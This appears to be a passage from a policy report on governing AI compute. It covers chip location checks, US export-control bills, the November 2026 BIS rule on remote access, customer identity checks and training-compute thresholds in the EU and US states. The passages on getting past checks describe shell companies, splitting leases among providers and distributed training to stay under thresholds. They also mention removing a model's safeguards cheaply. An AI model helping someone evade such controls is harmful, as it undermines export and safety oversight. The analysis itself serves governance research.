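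A chip that reports its own location would make some of this easier. The simplest method is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out southern China, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Someone who holds the chip can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless they extract the key and have a machine in Singapore answer instead. A chip that has gone offline gives no location, but inspectors could start by looking for the chips that have stopped replying.

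The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting when exported chips are diverted, according to the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Either location checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy the text. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill does not require surprise inspections, so an owner could move chips before the auditors came. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

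Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November, when it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American audits. The software should work with customers who cooperate, but it is unclear whether it would work against an owner who tries to defeat it. Mechanisms that resist tampering are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips to count FLOP would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

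By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had passed every year for half a century. None was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in the revised version as permanent, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. Negotiators replaced its ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission.

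Tracking new exports would miss the chips already in China. This matters a great deal if the goal is to keep China from reaching a fixed capability, since old chips can still train an old class of model. It matters less if the goal is to keep a relative lead or to limit how many copies of a model China can run, because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast that those sold before 2027 will soon be a small part of it.

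### Which aims fade first

The four ways in which capability spreads affect the aims of export controls differently.

| How capability spreads | Denying a fixed capability | Keeping a relative lead | Limiting copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling training costs | Fades in one to four years for a hundredfold gap in compute | Lasts while extra compute still improves models | Weakens slowly, as each chip serves more users |
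| Distillation | Fades sooner for skills that a model can learn from answers | Narrows, but large pre-training runs still need chips | Little change |
| Open weights | Ends on release for anyone with a suitable server | Narrows if the best open models stay only months behind | Becomes the main remaining effect |
| Inference-time scaling | Fades for a few important tasks | May grow, since the leader has more chips to spend on each task | Becomes more valuable, as each task uses more compute |

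In every row of the table, denying a fixed capability is the first aim of export controls to fail, and it fails fastest when model weights are openly released. The aim of keeping a relative lead is most vulnerable to distillation and to performance ceilings. A lead in chips would matter much less near such a ceiling.

Of the aims of export controls, limiting how many copies of an AI model can run lasts longest, because none of the four developments supplies anyone with chips. Inference-time scaling makes this limit more important, although older or smuggled chips can do some of the extra computation. Chinese chip manufacturing is a larger threat to the limit, which now depends more on controlling memory and chipmaking machines than on whether BIS licenses another batch of H200s.

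## Identity checks on cloud customers

Controls on chip sales don't limit how many copies of a model a country's companies can run if they can rent chips elsewhere. Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not import advanced Nvidia chips could lease them in Malaysia, for example, send their programs and data over the internet, and receive the trained model back.

### Why renting escaped the controls on selling

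American export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. In a cloud lease, the chips stay in the provider's building and the customer gets only the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore used to advise that supplying computing capacity was not an export, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the rule that changed this.

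An October 2023 control barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review points out that the text did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that used it remotely. Most of the industry assumed it was not. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), data centres in South-east Asia openly served Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, while Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years.

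Renting out chips gives a government one advantage over selling them, because a cloud provider can end a lease within minutes, while a sold chip is hard to take back. To use that advantage, the provider has to know who its customers are.

### What a provider has to find out

Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where they help prevent money laundering. Applied to cloud computing, they can require a provider to do four things.

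- Verify identity, by matching the name on an account to official documents and a means of payment.
- Trace ownership. A customer registered in Singapore may belong to a holding company in Hong Kong, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen.
- Measure scale, meaning how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Providers already record this for billing.
- Keep records, or report certain customers to an authority.

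Identity checks do not show the provider what the customer is computing. Many customers expect their provider not to inspect their work, and a training run on private data can look like other heavy computing from the outside. The scale of a job therefore serves as a proxy for its purpose, but a poor one when a dangerous job is small.

### An order, a proposal and a bill

The first American attempt to require identity checks on cloud customers targeted hackers who rented American servers. Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of foreign account holders. These providers rent out computing capacity on which customers run their own software.

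Three years later, in January 2024, the Commerce Department (2024) proposed minimum standards for customer identification programmes. Providers would choose their own methods according to risk, keep the records for two years, hold their foreign resellers to the same standard and certify their programmes every year, according to a summary by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Companies with good security practices could seek an exemption.

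The proposal also drew on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. That part would have required providers to report any foreign customer who used their service to train a large AI model that might help with malicious cyber activity, according to the official abstract reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Taking additional steps to address the national emergency* (2024). The AI order lapsed in January 2025. The 2021 order did not lapse with it, but the identity checks it called for seem to have gone no further than a proposal. As of April 2026, the last event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* is the close of public consultation on 29 April 2024.

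Congress instead considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and punish under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The definition of remote access in the U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, such as operating a chip in Virginia from Shanghai. Latham & Watkins (2026) reported that the bill was in the Senate Banking Committee in the spring, and it had not become law when BIS acted without it in November.

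### The rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule on 16 November, which took effect when it was published three days later. An agency can put such a rule into force before taking comments, which BIS invited until 19 January 2027. The timing was partly due to a scandal. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting late on Megaspeed.

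The rule regulates the hardware, not cloud services directly. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The data centre can be in any foreign country. BIS will review applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions applies.

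Several provisions make the duty broader than it first appears.

- BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and resources as a unified whole. A digital link is enough.
- A change of use counts as a transfer. If an operator fills its data centre with European customers and later gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
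- "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. A seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew.
- Sellers must warn recipients that a later change to a restricted use will need permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
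- BIS can write to a company and require a licence for particular goods, buyers or destinations that it considers too risky.

The duty to check customers therefore falls on both the server manufacturer and the operator that buys its servers. The manufacturer used to have to know only its buyer, but now has to know the buyer's tenants too. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint expected operators in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia to need to know their customers' workloads as well, according to Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*.

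Data centres that already gave listed companies "significant" capacity have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain what happens to an operator that applies in time and gets no answer. The rule also gives no criteria for the case-by-case review.

One exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks videos in a feed or suggests products in a shop. The system must do nothing else and generate no new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. This exempts much of the ordinary business of social media and shopping companies. But the same chips can train a language model at other times, so the exemption depends on monitoring what the customer runs, which identity checks don't do.

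The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the chips will be used, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. The exception for American-owned buyers requires monthly reports from the supplier. It does not cover the data-centre control, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence to provide Chinese customers with more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

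### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, at roughly 16,000 TPP each. National Law Review, using Nvidia's exact rating, calculates 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice as much computing power in a year without a licence, and WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low.

At the speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier for H100s, their total over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, is

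750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table compares this with training runs whose size the developers disclosed or Epoch AI estimated.

| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of the 90-day total | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.4 | 4 months |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9 | 2.2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 16 | 4 years |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 28 | 7 years |

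These times are upper estimates for a skilled team, which might halve them by training mostly on 8-bit numbers.

A company that stays under the limit therefore could not train a new flagship model, but it could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in a few months. The limit barely slows distillation. Training a student model on 16 million saved answers, at the roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP calculated earlier, would take less than a day, though pre-training that student from scratch would take most of a year.

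Better algorithms will make the threshold less effective unless BIS lowers it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, in two years 90 days on 750 chips will be enough to train a model that takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train now, roughly GPT-4's training compute. If they improve sixfold a year, the figure is about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the estimate for GPT-5. BIS could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more companies that only want to run a chatbot for their customers.

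The threshold is also odd because it counts what a data centre supplies to all the listed companies together. An operator with ten Chinese tenants using 80 H100s each exceeds it, although none of the tenants could train much. A single Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total, without putting any of them over the threshold.

### Objections to the rule

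Lawyers doubt that BIS had the power to do all this. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute, then went ahead when the Senate did not pass the bill. Requiring a licence to sell chips to a certain kind of data centre fits existing law fairly well, but the 90-day demand on operators who are only continuing a service fits it badly. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that a licence would lift in that case.

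BIS also claims that much of the trade was illegal all along. It says the 2023 words "for an entity" always covered a data centre in which a Chinese company was the real buyer or used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, and they fit poorly with the agency's earlier advice that computing capacity was outside its rules.

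The government also produced the rule in an unusual way. BIS skipped prior notice and comment, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The agency's announcement attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This matters because BIS has to enforce the text, and analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* had already found drafting errors in it.

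Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, which leaves a large gap in export controls. National Law Review traces this gap to the rules' definitions, under which a chip installed in Texas doesn't count as an export because it has never left the country. The US government could monitor such a site more easily than one in Johor, and could shut it down. But no American rule currently appears to require the site's operator to ask who is renting, because the 2024 proposal to require this never took effect.

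Governments in the region object to the US rule on AI chip exports mainly on economic grounds. Singapore, which has about 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, said its ministries were studying the rule and discussing with Washington how local companies could keep trusted access. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reported that the rule splits the market, because American cloud companies can import chips into Singapore without a licence and local rivals can't. Analysts thought Malaysia had the most to lose. The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction".

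Nvidia had lobbied against any limit on remote access, arguing that it would backfire. Shah similarly worries that Chinese developers face a severe shortage in the short term and a strong reason to build on Chinese hardware in the long term. The same argument is made about chip sales, and the evidence from Huawei's limited output applies here too. The rule's defenders have a stronger case here in one respect, because a company that has been renting abroad has built up no stock of American chips to fall back on.

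Chinese companies behaved as though the rule would bind them. Reuters reported on 12 November that they were hurrying to lock in overseas capacity ahead of the rule, and Moonshot cancelled its lease of B300s afterwards. But these are large, well-known companies signing large contracts under their own names, which is the easiest case for any identity check.

### How a customer can get past the checks

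A customer that wants to hide its owner can sign the lease through a shell company registered in a third country with local directors. The November rule therefore requires data centres to look for indirect ownership and control. BIS has also extended the word "for" to cover a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a company inside one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Checks can still fail because they depend on documents, and nominee owners are used to keep the real owner's name out of them.

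Checking where a customer's money comes from exposes shell companies more reliably than checking their paperwork. At $2 per chip per hour, 750 H100s cost about $3.2 million for 90 days, and a new firm with no products and no other customers has to explain how it got that money. The resellers who opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models paid in small amounts that looked like ordinary subscriptions. A customer leasing a training cluster can't disguise its payments that way unless it splits up the lease.

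A customer can hide the total size of its work by splitting it among providers, since each provider can check the customer honestly and still see only one modest account. If the customer then joins the sites over the internet, they may well become linked data centres under the rule, but no single operator would know this, and the licence duty depends on knowledge. Sellers and data centres keep the records of their customer checks and hand them over when BIS asks, so nobody routinely adds up one customer's leases across companies. BIS could do so if companies had to report every listed-country customer above, say, 100 chips, but the rule contains no reporting duty that broad.

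Until recently, a customer would have gained little by splitting a training run across sites, because chips in a training cluster normally exchange results after every step, over links of 400 gigabits a second or more. Newer methods, the best known being Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, let each site train its own copy of the model for several steps, then send only a compressed summary of the changes. The sites average these summaries and continue training, and an ordinary broadband line can be enough for the exchange.

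In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, modelled how far someone could take this under a much stricter regime than the American one, an international agreement requiring registration of any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. The simulated developer keeps every site below that size, connects the sites at 100 megabits a second and has up to two years.

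| Training compute reached | Cost of hardware | Comparable quality if trained at one well-designed site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | about the same |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

Training on scattered chips wastes much of their work because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging many copies loses progress. Small sites also have little memory, so they can hold only small models, which the developer trains on more data than the models can use well. At 10^25 FLOP, scattered training costs about three times as much as training on a single cluster. At 10^26 FLOP, the extra cost is so high that only a state or a very rich company would consider it.

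Rahman's model extrapolates a long way. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the middle row, and the efficiency estimates come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. Rahman also assumes a developer with all the data it needs. Rahman acknowledges that the top of the table is speculative, but the finding that someone could cross 10^25 FLOP this way looks fairly safe.

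Splitting a training run across sites to stay under the threshold is easier under the November rule, since each site can be almost 50 times larger than Rahman allowed. Nine sites just under the threshold would match GPT-4's training compute in 90 days if no work were wasted. If half the work were wasted, it would take eighteen sites, which would cost around $58 million to rent. Satellites wouldn't help find them, because each site draws about one megawatt and satellites reliably identify only data centres above ten megawatts.

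Rahman rejects two technical remedies, capping internet speeds because it would harm all users, and monitoring traffic because the exchanges are encrypted and too small to distinguish from ordinary use. Rahman keeps four other remedies and rates their effectiveness by personal judgement.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against a state | How it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Scattered training needs more chips in total, so missing ones add up |
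| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Hundreds of sites need many installers, any of whom can report |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | One discovered site can expose the rest |

Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. The Senate has passed a bill to offer the same reward for reporting chip smuggling. Most chips already sold have no location checks, and Rahman notes that a developer could mix old, untracked chips with new ones in the same run.

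The developer owns the sites in Rahman's scenario, and a rule about cloud customers does not cover privately owned chips, because no cloud provider is there to check the owner's identity. A check is possible only when the chips are sold. The November rule, unlike the 2024 proposal, imposes part of its duty at that point. The table shows how each would treat some typical cases, assuming the customer is Chinese.

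| How the customer gets computing power | November 2026 rule | The 2024 proposal, had it taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia under its own name | Licence needed | Identity check if the provider is American or resells for one |
| Rents the same number in Texas | Not covered | Identity check, and a report for some large training runs |
| Rents through a shell company abroad | Licence needed if the checks reveal the owner | Identity check, with the same weakness |
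| Rents 500 from each of four unconnected providers | Each below the threshold | Separate identity checks, with no total |
| Owns the chips | Controls on the sale only | Not covered |
| Rents 16 to run a downloaded model | Far below the threshold | Identity check if the provider is American or resells for one |

### When a downloaded model needs only a few chips

Sixteen H100s, enough to run an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, total about 256,000 TPP, or 2% of the licensing threshold. A customer could run 46 more copies before needing a licence. At the rates DeepSeek published for its own servers, 750 chips could serve about 38,000 conversations at once, or make about 45,000 hacking attempts a week at the 50-million-token budget that AISI used for such tasks. The rule does not address this use because it is meant to impede the training of advanced models.

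BIS could not fix this by lowering the threshold. At 16 chips, it would cover universities, hospitals and any firm that runs a model for its own staff, and their use of the chips would look much like a criminal's.

Identity checks without a threshold, like those proposed in 2024, would rarely stop an attack, but they would record a name, a payment and a date. If the person who broke into South Korean banks with a DeepSeek model had rented the servers, such records would give investigators a place to start, and the provider could close the account and warn others. An attacker who used a stolen identity or their own server would escape these checks too. The checks therefore work best against people who are careless or in a hurry, and only where the provider's country requires them.

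Large-scale use will remain visible for longer, since most organisations that need thousands of chips will have to rent or buy them from a supplier who can question the customer. Inference-time scaling should increase the number of users who need that many chips.

### Checks on users of model services

The company that runs a model for customers knows more about what they are doing than the company that rents out the chips, because it receives their requests. It can link a name to attempts to write malware, while the cloud provider would see only that a processor was in use. Anthropic's identity checks on suspected resellers are an early, limited version of this.

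BIS reads the November rule to mean that a data centre's capacity can count as serving a listed company if a customer from elsewhere uses it to provide AI models to that company. So if a French developer rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt and sells model access to a Chinese retailer, whoever supplies the data centre's next batch of chips could need a licence. How to count the retailer's share is unclear, since the same chips process every customer's requests. The provision concerns where a corporate customer is headquartered and doesn't require anyone to verify the person using the model.

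A general duty to verify users would help while the strongest model is closed. Its owner could reserve the most dangerous capabilities for people it has identified and ban those who misuse them. The resellers who replaced banned accounts within hours would need a new, convincing identity for each one. But the duty would restrict access to each new capability only until an open-weight model matched it, which currently takes four to seven months.

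Companies that host open-weight models could check their users as well. Because running a trillion-parameter model privately takes two servers and some skill, many people who could download one will pay a host a few dollars instead. A host that knows who its customers are can cut them off. But there are many hosts in many countries, so a user who fails a check at one can try another.

Verifying everybody would also require hundreds of millions of people to hand identity documents to AI companies, which would have to keep them safe, and people without documents would lose access. A narrower duty to check identity only when an account's volume is very high or its requests trip a filter for dangerous subjects seems easier to defend. It would miss some misuse that is split into small, harmless-looking requests, but so would a check on everyone, because knowing a user's name does not reveal that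 such a request is part of something harmful.

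## Training-compute thresholds

Requiring identity checks for every user would burden hundreds of millions of harmless people, and requiring every AI model to be tested for catastrophic risks would burden many harmless developers. To pick out the few developers who should do more, several governments count the FLOP used in training. Developers above a set number must assess risks, publish safety plans or report accidents, while the rest have few or no duties.

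Developers can legally cross a training-compute threshold without asking permission. The compute count is useful mainly because it is available early. A developer reserves its chips before a large training run starts, so it knows the approximate total before there is a model to test.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act places light duties on developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of the strongest. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both conditions but can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright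 policy and publish a summary of the training data. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for H100s, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 chips running for 90 days, or about $14 million at $2 per chip per hour. In 2024 only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's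 *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

A provider has to estimate its model's total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed the threshold. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this, and the heavier duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model, because the provider still has to manage the underlying risk.

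The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold must come forward and, if it wants an exemption, prove that the model is harmless enough, whereas the Commission has to find a model below the threshold itself, gather evidence and justify its decision.

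The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission accepts a simple formula for the count:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U the average share of that speed in use. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have passed 10^25. Unlike TPP, this measure counts operations equally at any precision, so the same chips reach the threshold in about half the time when they train on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

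The training-compute total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer throws away. It leaves out failed experiments, safety tests and, in distillation, the training of the teacher model.

The student model described earlier, with 100 billion parameters, took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train and another 2 × 10^22 to train on 16 million saved answers. Generating those answers would add about 6 × 10^22 if the teacher used a trillion parameters for each token, since producing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter. The total is about 9.1 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward this total, though it may have been a hundred times as much.

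The Commission also holds a company responsible for a model it didn't build if changing that model takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below the one-third limit.

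The Commission reasons that a change of this size can alter a model's risks in ways the original provider could not foresee. But some small changes do that too. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from a recent Zhipu model cost a few thousand dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, $5,000 buys about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/900 of the limit. So although compute is a reasonable guide to how much new material a model has learned, it is a poor guide to whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

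### Three American states and a revoked order

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 set the higher American threshold. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Ansari notes that it also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold reappeared in state law.

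California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer does later counts towards the total. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, who must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and send the state summaries of their risk assessments.

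The statute describes a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power on the model, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's model seems to fall outside the definition. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, did not contain this phrase, so the start-up's position there is less clear.

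New York at first went further by covering distilled models. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the act as signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them. An early bill from the New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This was meant to cover smaller models that take little compute to train, but a regulator would have had to prove both where the smaller model's training data came from and that its capabilities were similar.

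The legislature then repealed and replaced that article, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and California's definition has no distillation clause. New York now also uses the $500 million revenue test to identify large developers, and enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

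Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law uses the same template of definitions and thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it also requires independent audits.

### How well the number picks out strong models

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so most comparisons rely on outside estimates. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates and developers' own disclosures. The figure for Kimi K2 is the product of 6 FLOP per parameter per token (a rule of thumb), the 32 billion parameters that the model uses for each token, and the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot said it trained on. A model counts as near the frontier if it was within about seven months of the best model when it came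 out, which is a matter of judgement.

| Model | Released | Training compute in FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | More than GPT-5 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | Just under 10^24 | No | No | No |
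| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |

The EU's compute threshold covers three of the five models near the frontier and misses DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both Chinese open-weight models. The US threshold covers only one of the five. Neither covers a weak model, because the only weak model in the table is also small. Six models are too few to give reliable error rates, and a different selection would change the counts.

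GPT-5 is the most awkward case for treating training compute as a measure of ability. OpenAI released it about six months after GPT-4.5, and it was the stronger model, but Epoch AI thinks it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI seems to have gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller base model than from another very large pre-training run. If the estimates are right, the American threshold of 10^26 falls between the two models, so it covers GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 would only need to be too low by a factor of 1.5 for that model to be covered as well.

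Some of these misses may be temporary. If DeepSeek's training compute grew fivefold a year, the general rate for frontier models, its models would pass 10^25 FLOP about eight months after V3 and 10^26 after about two years. A chip shortage would delay both.

### Why one number goes out of date in two directions

A training-compute threshold has to change over time, whether it is meant to track the frontier of AI development or a particular level of danger. To keep covering only the leading models, it has to rise as fast as their training compute, about fivefold a year. To keep covering every model at least as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model was when the threshold was set, it has to fall as algorithms improve, by about two-thirds a year on the older estimate.

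| Years later | Number needed to follow the frontier | Number needed to follow the original capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

After three years the two numbers differ by a factor of more than 3,000. If legislators leave the threshold at 10^25, both kinds of error therefore result. Each year the law covers more models that are well behind the leaders, and the models it exempts just below the threshold get stronger.

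The laws in force are meant to cover frontier models. The Commission says that "high impact capabilities" are not a fixed level and expects the standard to rise. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they still apply to models at the frontier. A two-year-old model that could help someone make a weapon therefore falls outside that purpose once enough stronger models exist, however dangerous it still is.

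### The critics and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, even though Falcon had more than 20 times as many parameters and had come out only seven months earlier. Better data and further training can improve a model a great deal while adding little to its FLOP count, and the count excludes compute spent on longer reasoning when people use the model.

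Later events have strengthened her argument. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) summarised the view that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the EU's compute threshold. Efficiency also varies so much between developers that two models trained with the same number of FLOPs can differ greatly in ability.

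Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the Act's recital, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls it "one of the relevant approximations". Defenders argue that a first filter should be easy to apply, available early and hard to manipulate without giving something up, and that it doesn't have to measure danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

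The defence of compute thresholds is strongest at the top of the range. Mertens and colleagues found that training compute explains most of the differences in performance there, so a company that kept its flagship model below the threshold to avoid the duties would probably fall behind its competitors. Wrongly including a model also places a fairly small burden on its developer. The developer has to complete some paperwork and a round of tests, which a company able to spend $14 million on a single training run can presumably afford, and EU law lets it argue for an exemption. This favours setting the threshold somewhat too low, though the argument would be poor if crossing it meant a ban.

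Compute thresholds are harder to verify than their defenders sometimes admit. SB 53 calls for the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that parties other than the developer can check, and a FLOP count is hard for them to check. Ansari points out that no jurisdiction he examined can independently confirm the compute that developers report.

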